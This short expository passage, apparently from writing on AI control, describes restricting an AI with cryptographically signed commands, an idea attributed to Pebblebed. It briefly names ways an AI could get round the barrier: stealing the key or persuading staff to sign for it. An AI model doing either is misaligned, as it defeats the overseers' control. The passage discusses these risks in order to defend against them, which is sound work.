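People can also make some of an AI's behaviour predictable by restricting what it can do. Suppose a laboratory's equipment accepts only commands signed with a secret key. If the signature method is sound, the staff can be confident that an AI without the key won't forge a command, even if they can't predict what else it will try. This is the kind of barrier Pebblebed has in mind. The staff would still have to ensure that the AI couldn't steal the key or persuade someone to sign for it.
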